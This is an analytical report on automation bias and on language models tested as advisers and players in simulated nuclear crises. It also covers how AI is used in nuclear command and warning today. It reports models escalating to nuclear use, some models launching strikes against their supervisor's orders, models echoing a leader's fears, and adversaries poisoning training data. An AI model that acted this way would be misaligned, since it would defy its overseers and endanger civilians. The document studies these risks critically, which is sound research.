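Experience reduces over-reliance on automated advice but does not eliminate it. In medical studies that Stein reviewed, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases. In one large trial, accurate AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. Explaining the biased advice did not make a significant difference. A clinic using such a tool could therefore gain a little accuracy on most patients and lose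 much more on cases where the tool is biased.

Pilots have also trusted automation too much. Some shut down an engine in a flight simulator because of a false automated alert, after saying beforehand that they would not. Exposing pilots to deliberate automation failures during training helped more than warning them that the automation might fail.

Most of this research concerns specialised software, but people can also trust language models too much. *The Unintended Negative Consequences*, a 2026 review of AI in psychology, cites a randomised trial in which physicians followed a language model's diagnostic suggestions even when the suggestions were wrong.

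The errors of a more accurate machine can be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with tools that were always highly accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied. Users who have checked a tool many times and found it correct have less reason to check it again.

A more accurate tool can still make people safer even if they check it less, as long as its error rate falls by a larger factor than the share of errors they miss rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool is wrong once in 100 cases and its users miss 20% of the errors. One case in 500 then goes wrong. If engineers cut the error rate to one in 300, but users check less and miss 90% of the errors, one case in about 333 goes wrong, which is worse. If engineers cut the error rate to one in 1,000 and users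 still miss 90% of the errors, only one case in about 1,100 goes wrong.

### What officers say about trusting AI

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Most were between 36 and 55, and the American military draws its generals and admirals from such officers.

Each officer read descriptions of a large war in which the US Army had adopted a new AI-enabled technology against a powerful enemy. Lushenko varied nine features at random, including the technology's purpose, its precision, its independence from human control, who regulated it, and the casualties. Officers rated their trust in each version, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate how much each one changed the rating.

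Civilian deaths affected officers' trust most, with the highest number lowering it by 0.31. The highest level of precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with the lowest. Trust was 0.09 lower for fully autonomous systems than for those that shared control with a person, and international regulation raised trust by about the same amount. Whether China or Russia had also adopted the technology made little difference. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

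These officers clearly do not accept AI without question. But they rated a technology described on paper and never had to decide whether to follow its advice. People do not always act as they say they will, as shown by the pilots who shut down engines they had said they would leave running. Lushenko thinks the results apply to strategic decisions, although his scenario described an army technology in a war already under way. An officer judging whether a war is about to begin would not know how many civilians had died or whether the system had helped.

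Officers may also use a system despite distrusting it. Lushenko warned in an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), that officers can approve technologies they do not trust.

### Two shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three people. The system had wrongly classified friendly aircraft as threats, and the crews acted on that information. Stein cites an analysis that blamed unwarranted trust in the machine and attributed that trust to training and organisational culture as well as to the crews. Horowitz and Kahn add that established practice favoured the automated settings.

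In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues attribute this to the opposite mistake. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own wrong judgement.

On this account, the Vincennes crew would have spared the airliner if they had trusted their computer more. A general instruction to trust computers less would therefore have been bad advice for them, although more distrust might have saved the aircraft over Iraq. The crews needed a way to check whether the machine was right in each case, such as a second source of information and enough time to use it. Officers at the American command posts had both during the false alerts of 1979 and 1980.

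### A simulated nuclear crisis

A workshop held by the European Leadership Network, a group of past, present and future European leaders, came closer to nuclear decisions. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes how strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated crisis. Each group played it first with ordinary intelligence and diplomacy, then with deepfakes, cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation, and finally with warnings about points where bias might enter their decisions.

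Participants often treated an AI output as confirmation when it fitted what their group already believed, and were more likely to set it aside than to explore it when it contradicted those beliefs. Few groups described stopping to ask what assumptions were built into the model or how they would detect an error in it. Participants also worried that a confident estimate of a low chance of war could tempt leaders to take greater risks.

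Pogrebna and Paul's workshop is useful for suggesting what to test, but it cannot show how common these reactions are. The paper does not report how often they occurred, and many of the observations are participants' opinions about how real leaders would behave. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so people may have acted differently in the last round because they had learned the scenario, not because of the warnings.

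The selective trust it describes is plausible and would be hard to fix by changing how much people trust machines in general. Leaders who expect an attack would accept an alarming estimate and dismiss a reassuring one, and calm leaders would do the reverse, so the machine would strengthen whichever view they already held.

### From aircraft to nuclear warning

The aircraft task resembles checking a launch detector more than it resembles checking a program that estimates intentions. An officer who doubts a satellite warning can look at radar data, much as a cadet can look again at a wing tip, but an analyst has no picture of an enemy's intentions to look at. The cadets' low error rate comes entirely from rounds in which they could have found the answer themselves, so it gives little reason to expect equally few errors when an analyst reviews a computed probability of war.

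Saying that a program has been tested also means less when the program estimates intentions, because nobody can check its forecasts against real nuclear attacks. An official might truthfully say that a warning model had been extensively tested if programmers had checked its software and inputs. Users who respond to such descriptions as the cadets did could then trust the model's forecasts for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

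The experiments probably overstate or understate how often a real warning crew would follow bad advice, but it is hard to say which. Participants saw ten pictures and had no record of the adviser's past performance. A warning officer may have watched the same equipment work properly for years, which Lyell and Coiera's review suggests would make its errors harder to catch. But Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, and the stakes of a nuclear launch are higher than those of any laboratory task.

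Neither aircraft study could measure what people do when a machine fails to warn them, because participants could not change their answers in rounds without advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested this with software that warns clinicians about dangerous prescriptions. Participants missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on incorrect alerts, but prescribing errors fell sharply when the alerts were right. Similarly, a warning centre could catch more of the attacks its software recognises while its officers pay less attention to the kinds the software cannot detect.

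Adding people to the decision may not help much. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag.

Even officers who judge a machine's accuracy correctly may have to act as if they trusted it more. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures could require personnel to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and that the organisation, not anyone's automation bias, would be the source of such a failure. Strategic Air Command's standing order to alert bomber crews at any sign of attack had this effect in June 1980. Procedures can also limit reliance on the machine, as the later rule did by normally requiring the duty officer to check the sensor data first.

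## Language models as analysts and players in simulated nuclear crises

Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, can answer questions, write analysis and choose between actions. Since 2024, researchers have had them play national leaders in simulated crises and recorded how often they escalated. The results depend heavily on the test. In two experiments published in August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike in at least 93% of runs of a simple game, but recommended one in fewer than 2% of its answers to a set of crisis questions.

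These experiments mostly measure how a model acts in a leader's place. They give much less evidence about how well it would judge whether an enemy was about to attack, which is what a warning agency would want it to do.

### The first wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, even when the simulation began without a conflict, and a few runs ended in sudden violence or nuclear use.

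Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* identifies GPT-4-Base as the most escalatory model and the only one whose developer had not trained it with human feedback. In that training, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they prefer. Commercial chatbots are trained this way, so GPT-4-Base's behavior was a poor guide to that of any model an official would be likely to use.

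*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts, which most later work does not do. In the study, 107 national security experts played a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options, and models simulated teams of players in the same game. The humans and the models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, the models differed from the experts and from one another. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked for a team's whole discussion or only its decisions. The simulated players hardly responded to each other in discussions, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background.

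All these models are now obsolete, but newer ones have behaved badly too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Models with stronger reasoning did no better.

### Payne's games between frontier models

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known recent simulation, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

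The models chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Limited nuclear strike (450 or more) | Threat against cities (850 or more) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
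|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 in 95% of the games, which Payne reports as the share with tactical nuclear use. The true share may be lower, because the actions at 850 and 950 are threats of a strategic strike. A model that went straight from conventional war to one of these threats would apparently count as having used nuclear weapons, even though it had fired none.

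The models usually explained their choices in terms of credibility. Claude, playing a declining power, argued that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked. GPT-5.2 described one set of nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold", though he had no human players to compare them with (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

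Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost every game against another model when there was no deadline and won 75% when there was one. With a deadline, its median peak action rose from 175, the deployment of tactical nuclear weapons, to 900. Claude won all its games against other models without a deadline but only a third of those with one.

Other experimenters have also found that a known end point increases conflict. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) covers 320 games among four models. Under the basic rules, 65% of games ended in war. When the models knew that the tenth period would be the last, every game ended in war. Letting them communicate cut the rate to 42.5%. A player who knows that a round is the last has no future cooperation to lose by attacking. In Payne's games, however, the deadline scenarios also had different stakes, so he cannot say how much of the change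 came from the deadline itself.

### How much of the escalation came from the rules?

Payne's scoring gave a model that sought to win good reason to escalate further than its opponent. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the side that struck harder could still win.

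This may partly explain why no model made a concession in any of the 21 games, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from small gestures of restraint to surrender. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, who worked on both of the 2024 studies, is quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* as saying that AI seemed to understand "escalation, but not de-escalation", and that nobody really knew why. A game that offered some reward for settling a dispute would test this pattern better.

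Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from another rule, which gave any action at the nuclear level a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps. GPT-5.2 had chosen actions rated 725 and 950, and accidents raised both to 1,000. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. A forum post titled *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions how Payne designed and interpreted this rule, and how headlines presented the results. GPT-5.2's choices were extreme even without the accidents, because 725 already meant several nuclear strikes.

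In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got different results after changing Payne's design. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The models avoided war, and did so again when one side was given new tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear war followed. League and Dawson suspect that the objective matters more than the model, but they ran each version only a few times and changed more than one feature of Payne's design.

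Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' failure to de-escalate on their training texts. The classic works of nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few authors have explained how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after a few strikes. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts never reach the training data.

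Both explanations could be right. A model trained on many texts about coercion might behave calmly until someone tells it to win. League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one model, varying the objective and the format of the moves separately. This experiment would be cheap and would settle much of the argument.

### Asking the same question again

The largest test so far used single questions instead of games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models and varied the wording and the country the model was advising. Each model answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

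Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because the countries have different nuclear policies, which some of the models' explanations cited.

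The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. An official who wants that recommendation and asks five times has a 67% chance of getting it at least once ($1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$), and could then show colleagues only that answer.

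*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language a prompt is written in can change the decision. Nine models advised an imaginary country, Alpha, on the last move of a game against a rival without nuclear weapons. A launch would win immediately with no chance of retaliation, and the prompt did not mention casualties. When Alpha was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs and all French runs.

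Sonnet's launch rate depended more on the language it reasoned in than on the language of the question. Given an English prompt, it launched in 40% of runs with no instruction about which language to reason in, 93% when told to reason in English, and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Someone drafting a prompt would probably not expect so ordinary an instruction to more than double the launch rate. Touchent suggests that the rate was lower in Japanese because Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, but could not inspect the training data.

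GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments:

| Test | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Single questions about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Long game against another model | 17% of games (450 or more) |
| Payne, with deadline | Shorter game, often with national survival at stake | 100% of games (450 or more) |
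| Touchent | One move, with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

The rates measure different things, since a model has many chances to launch in a game but only one when it answers a question. Still, they make it unlikely that GPT-5.2 has a fixed willingness to use nuclear weapons. Touchent's rules made launching the winning move and attached no penalty to it, so a model that followed its instructions literally would launch.

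Users can also push a model towards caution. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the Rivera experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks from the ten runs. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by up to 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

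The experiment usefully showed that a user can make one model less aggressive, but not that the model's judgement improved. An adviser who always recommended calm would also do very well in this experiment, despite being dangerous during a real attack. A different prompt could presumably make the model more aggressive.

### Can a model tell whether an attack is coming?

In most of these simulations, the experimenters had already assessed the threat. In one scenario, Payne told both models that, according to intelligence reports, the opponent was making final preparations for a nuclear strike and that hesitation would mean annihilation. In one game with this scenario, Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn. That was reckless, but the prompt had supplied the frightening assessment, much as a bad strategic warning might.

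Claude questioned the assessment in another game with the same scenario. It suggested that both sides "may be misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning", and reduced its level of force. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had criticised American analysts for failing in 1984 to take this possibility seriously. This was a single game, so it does not show that a model would reach the same conclusion reliably.

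Payne's games contain some evidence about accuracy, because the models had to predict each other's moves. Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. That margin allowed large errors at the bottom of the scale, where a model that expected its opponent to recall an ambassador (10 points) would count as correct if the opponent began artillery exchanges and limited air strikes instead (60 points).

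The models also made some of their worst mistakes just before the most dangerous moves. On the final turn of one game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional offensive, reasoning that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out, but GPT-5.2 ordered multiple nuclear strikes. In a different game, Gemini noted that such "crying wolf" could hide preparations for a real strike, yet still predicted only a threat. An analyst who relies on an opponent's long record of restraint is likely to be wrong when the opponent stops holding back.

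GPT-5.2 also misread why Claude often went further than it had announced. It attributed this to "poor self-calibration", whereas Payne considers it a deliberate strategy. He describes GPT-5.2's error as projection, which resembles the mirror-imaging that the Board found in American estimates.

Tests of foreign-policy judgement provide even less evidence about accuracy. In an earlier benchmark, Jensen and other colleagues gave seven models 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and recorded which policies they preferred. The models were most aggressive when advising the United States or Britain. But the scenarios had no correct answers, so the benchmark could not measure how accurately a model predicted what another country would do.

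The games also have not tested how a model responds to an alarm. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a strategy game with an early-warning signal for nuclear launches. The signal worked only if a player could see an enemy silo, and it never went off. In all 46 matches that ended in nuclear attack, the loser did not know that a weapon was coming, so the experiment cannot show whether a warning would have made it retaliate.

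### What the forecasting results of 2026 show

AI systems have become very good at forecasting ordinary events. The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In the last one before the summer of 2026, humans came first and second and an AI came third, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls a statistical dead heat. AI systems took the top two places in the summer contest, which ended in September, AFP reported in October in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Each contest has about fifty questions. Some are about war, such as whether the United States would attack Iran.

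Metaculus has also compared the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *AI Forecasting in 2026* combines four quarters of these results and puts the professionals ahead. However, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that their lead fell from 20 points per question in spring 2025 to 0.26 on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on the institute's own test against people with outstanding forecasting records, though the institute last collected their forecasts in 2024.

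This skill would be useful to an intelligence agency, but it does not show that the same systems could estimate the chance of a first strike. Tournament questions are resolved within months. The 297 questions in Metaculus' spring tournament included how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public. Forecasters soon find out whether they were right, and developers can fix systems that do badly.

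A tournament made up entirely of very rare events would barely distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. If it had 300 unrelated questions, each about an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the probability that none of the events happened would be $0.999^{300}$, or about 74%. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, it would be about 97%. In either case the likely result is 300 answers of "no", so forecasters who disagreed tenfold about the danger would finish with nearly the same score.

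Practices that help bots win forecasting tournaments can also be harmful when events are very rare. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that, among the winning bots of autumn 2025, setting upper and lower limits on forecasts was the practice most strongly associated with better results. These limits protect a bot from large penalties for overconfident mistakes. But suppose the true daily chance of attack in calm times is 1 in 10,000, and a warning centre estimates it with a bot that never goes below 1%. An alarm from the detector in the earlier invented example would then appear to mean a 91% chance of attack instead of 9%.

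Many good forecasts also draw on other people's forecasts. *The Copier Line* looks at ForecastBench questions where forecasters could see a prediction market's price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it. There is no comparably reliable price for a secret decision in Moscow or Beijing.

A government planning a surprise attack would also try to mislead anyone forecasting it, whereas carmakers publish their delivery figures. And warning requires constantly revising forecasts as evidence arrives, which Metaculus (2026) does not require in its regular bot tournaments. Questions about mobilisations, missile tests and border clashes would be a closer test. These events happen often enough that forecasts about them can be scored, and a system that did well on hundreds of such questions would deserve more trust on the early stages of a crisis, though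 perhaps not on its final step.

### How a model's assessment could go wrong

Because there have been so few nuclear crises to learn from, a model may repeat history instead of analysing the current case. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model asked about a new crisis could follow the course of the Cuban missile crisis because so many of its training texts describe it. It could also treat public nuclear threats as sincere, since its training texts would contain many more of them than of the private doubts behind them.

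Models also invent facts and leave out important ones. League and Dawson note that invented details are a particular problem in long tasks, and that models present them with the same confidence as everything else. Suppose a model summarises 200 reports and adds an invented sentence saying that crews have loaded nuclear weapons onto bombers. The sentence would not stand out, and an officer would have to search the original reports to discover that none of them contained it. That search might take an hour, which would be available in a slow strategic review but not after an alarm. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, raises the related concern that such tools create an illusion of certainty in inherently uncertain crises.

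Another danger is that a model will agree with a leader who is already afraid. The KGB residencies supplied alarming reports because headquarters asked for them, and a model can respond to a leading question in the same way. In some prompts, Jensen and colleagues added that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for both GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models. The experiment measured recommendations, and a model might change its advice without changing its estimate of the danger.

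A model's tendency to agree with its user can make its assessment almost worthless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack is 1%, and that a model asked a neutral question gives an alarming answer in 80% of cases where an attack is coming and 10% of cases where none is. An alarming answer then raises the chance of attack to about 7.5%. Now suppose that when a leader first says he expects an attack, the same model gives an alarming answer in 95% of real cases and 60% of harmless ones. An alarming answer then raises the chance to only about 1.6%, but the leader will hear it as confirmation. Staff could reduce this problem by writing neutral questions that leave out the leader's opinion.

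An enemy could also feed a model false evidence. Forged orders or a fake video of missiles leaving a base could make a peaceful country look ready to attack, and staged routine activity could hide real preparations. A third country or a terrorist group might fake evidence to start a war between two other countries. If news sites and social media accounts repeated the forgery, a model that counted each copy as a separate source would make the same error as an analyst who counted one exercise as ten signs of war.

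Planted material can also influence a model more slowly, through its training data. League and Dawson cite research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found that when people question models in the language of a country that tightly controls its press, the answers are more favorable to that country's government. An analyst who asked about Russian intentions in Russian might therefore get a more flattering answer than one who asked in English. Panda and Reddie encourage strategists to write more about de-escalation so that future models will absorb it. The advice is sensible, but a hostile government could use the same method, publishing large amounts of text that makes its threats sound empty or its enemies sound aggressive.

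Using several tools may not catch these errors if they share a flaw. Suppose that each of five assessments has a 10% chance of being wrong, and officials follow the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time:

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

If all five come from the same model and share its blind spot, they will be wrong together, so the majority will be wrong 10% of the time. Repeating a question helps detect random variation but not a bias present in every run. Using models from different companies would help more, although companies train them on much of the same public text, and a forged report would reach all of them.

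### The case that AI could improve assessment

People also assess threats badly, and it seems a model could have reduced some of the failures in earlier cases. The Stasi had nearly 300 indicators but no figures for how often each occurred in peacetime. A model could estimate those frequencies from decades of records and trace ten of the signs to a single exercise. It could repeat this work every night without fatigue, and without a human analyst's career incentive to tell headquarters what it wants to hear.

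Former American officials also see a benefit during an attack. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on the National Security Council, argues that a model could combine intelligence faster and perhaps more accurately than people, giving a president more time. He points out that even a few minutes would matter; Blair's timetable allows only seven for the decision. The gain would disappear if officers had to spend those minutes checking the model's work.

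Models may be most useful for suggesting explanations that people have missed. Panda and Reddie reject models as substitutes for human players but would use them to help players think through an adversary's likely responses. An intelligence agency could ask a model for every plausible reason why Soviet aircraft had stopped flying, such as a public holiday or fear of an American attack. A single wrong probability could do much more harm than several bad suggestions, because analysts can often check suggestions against other evidence.

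The claim that machines are more consistent than people is weaker. All five runs agreed on fewer than half of Jensen and colleagues' escalation prompts, and nobody has tested how often human experts would agree on the same questions. But researchers can measure a model's inconsistency by asking it the same question thousands of times, which they could never do with a president's advisers.

Researchers could test assessment in a similar way. They could rewrite the evidence available in November 1983 with different countries and dates, so that a model would be less likely to recognise the case, and produce hundreds of versions. In some, the exercise would be harmless. In others, it would hide preparations for an attack, and in a third group, forged documents would support the wrong conclusion. The test would show whether a model could tell these versions apart and how easily alarmed wording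 in a question swayed its answer. The attacks would still be invented, so detecting all of them would show only that the model could recognise the kinds of attack its testers had imagined.

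## AI in nuclear command today and the rule of human control

The United States already uses software to combine data from the sensors that would detect a missile attack, and its armed forces use AI to analyse intelligence and find targets. No government has said that it lets a computer decide to fire nuclear weapons, and at least six of the nine nuclear states have declared that people keep control. Most of these declarations would still allow a program to produce the assessment that persuades a leader to launch.

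### What AI does in nuclear systems now

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 officials, academics and other specialists, held that February. Participants said that the United States already used "classic AI", which follows rules written by programmers, in several parts of its nuclear forces, for example to combine early-warning data from multiple command centres. They thought it was probably also exploring machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in training data, for its nuclear forces. They were unsure whether it was considering generative AI such as ChatGPT, which uses such patterns to produce text or images.

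By this definition, the NORAD computers that sent false warnings in 1980 might count as AI, since they also applied fixed rules to sensor data. The workshop's finding therefore doesn't show that missile warning systems use anything like a modern chatbot.

Two American projects would bring newer software into missile warning. Agahi describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither project is evidence that a warning centre is using such software today.

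The Northrop software would be much easier to test than software that looks for hidden connections, because engineers can check its answers against real rocket launches. But even a perfect version would not have prevented the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995. That rocket had the speed and path of a missile, so the software would have correctly kept it on the screen. Software that looks for hidden connections could have helped by finding Norway's notice of the launch. It could also connect ten signs of one exercise and present them as preparation for war, and there are no real nuclear attacks on which to test it.

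American commanders describe a larger role for AI without saying exactly what it does. Admiral Richard Correll, head of STRATCOM, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and helped it interpret large streams of data (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). In August he listed integrating AI among the tasks of nuclear modernisation, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. His remarks could cover anything from maintenance records to attack assessment. He also had reason to emphasise AI, because the Pentagon had told its commands to build an "AI-first" workforce.

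Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, see less activity. In a June 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, they said nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. However, it was also adding AI to the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

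These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the workshop participants counted old rule-based software, Correll was talking about his whole command, and Scharre and Depp were comparing the Pentagon's current priorities. Together they suggest that the United States has long automated parts of launch detection but has put little modern AI directly into nuclear command. One reason is that much of the American system was, according to the workshop participants, too old to run current AI. They saw its replacement as a chance to decide where AI belongs. ChinaTalk describes AI as already "starting to creep into" early-warning and command systems.

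Much less is public about other countries. The best-known Russian example is Perimeter, the Soviet system for ordering retaliation. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), it monitored for a nuclear attack and, if it lost contact with the leadership, passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer. Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority but left the launch to a person. They consider it possible that Russia could automate the launch as well, but do not say that it has.

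The American workshop also heard from two specialists on China, and participants mainly discussed whether China's actions should affect American choices. The Pentagon's figures for how quickly Chinese satellites detect launches don't show whether the satellites use AI. This secrecy is itself dangerous, because a government that knows little about a rival's software may assume the worst. Participants worried that states would wrongly believe an enemy had connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system. In a crisis, that belief could make an enemy's false alarm seem as dangerous as a decision to attack.

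### Predicting a launch before it happens

The US military calls action against a missile before it is fired "left of launch", because it comes to the left of the launch on a timeline. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a June 2026 investigation, traces the first public use of the phrase to a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the US Army and Navy. Left-of-launch methods include cyberattacks, sabotage and air strikes on launchers. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued in 2019 that a new Pentagon review had made attacks on launchers part of missile defence, and that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

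To stop a missile this way, a government has to find it and judge that its owner is about to use it. Software can help find the missile by searching satellite pictures for a launcher, and another photograph can show whether the software was right. Judging whether the owner will fire is strategic warning, the same task the KGB's model and watch lists had. Here, though, the government may have only hours to decide, and it may bomb a target if it concludes that an attack is coming.

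North Korea has tested many missiles, so a program could learn which vehicle movements usually come before a launch, and its predictions could be checked against the next test. But North Korea itself has launched missiles only in tests and drills, so there are no examples of it preparing a real attack for the program to learn from. If crews prepare a missile the same way for a test and an attack, the program could correctly predict a launch without being able to distinguish a test from the start of a war.

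The New Republic's main example of a company in this field is Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million contract with the US Air Force for an AI platform for strategic decisions. A trade publication reported in 2024 that the firm was tracking North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government. Its product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and 25,000 of them (78%) were accurate.

That percentage means little without knowing what the predictions were about. If nine-tenths of the events in question never happened, a program that always predicted "no" would have scored 90%. Even a favourable reading would not make the product a reliable warning of nuclear attack. Suppose that it would correctly identify 78% of days before an attack and 78% of quiet days. In a quiet year it would give about 80 false warnings ($0.22 \times 365$). On a calm day, when the chance of attack is 1 in 10,000,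 a warning would multiply the odds by 0.78/0.22, or about 3.5:

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 3.5 \approx \frac{1}{2{,}800}$$

In a severe crisis, if the chance was 1% before the warning, it would be about 3.5% afterwards. An analyst might reasonably ask for more satellite pictures on that basis, but bombing another country's nuclear launchers would be far more likely to start a nuclear war than prevent one.

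General Stanley McChrystal, who advises Rhombus, has written that the company predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine better than the American national security establishment did. He has an interest in the company's success, and American officials had publicly warned of an invasion for weeks beforehand. The invasion also required Russia to move well over 100,000 troops to the border. A government that keeps some missiles ready to fire at all times could launch them without such visible preparations.

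The best argument for these tools is that they can also calm people down. Rhombus officials told Politico that during a flare-up between India and Pakistan, they had identified activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear escalation. If the company's account is right, its program provided evidence that an alarming sign had an ordinary explanation, which the KGB's residencies rarely did in their reporting. This is a sensible use, but mistaken reassurance can also be very dangerous, so analysts would have to test how often the software labeled real preparations as harmless as well as how often it raised false alarms.

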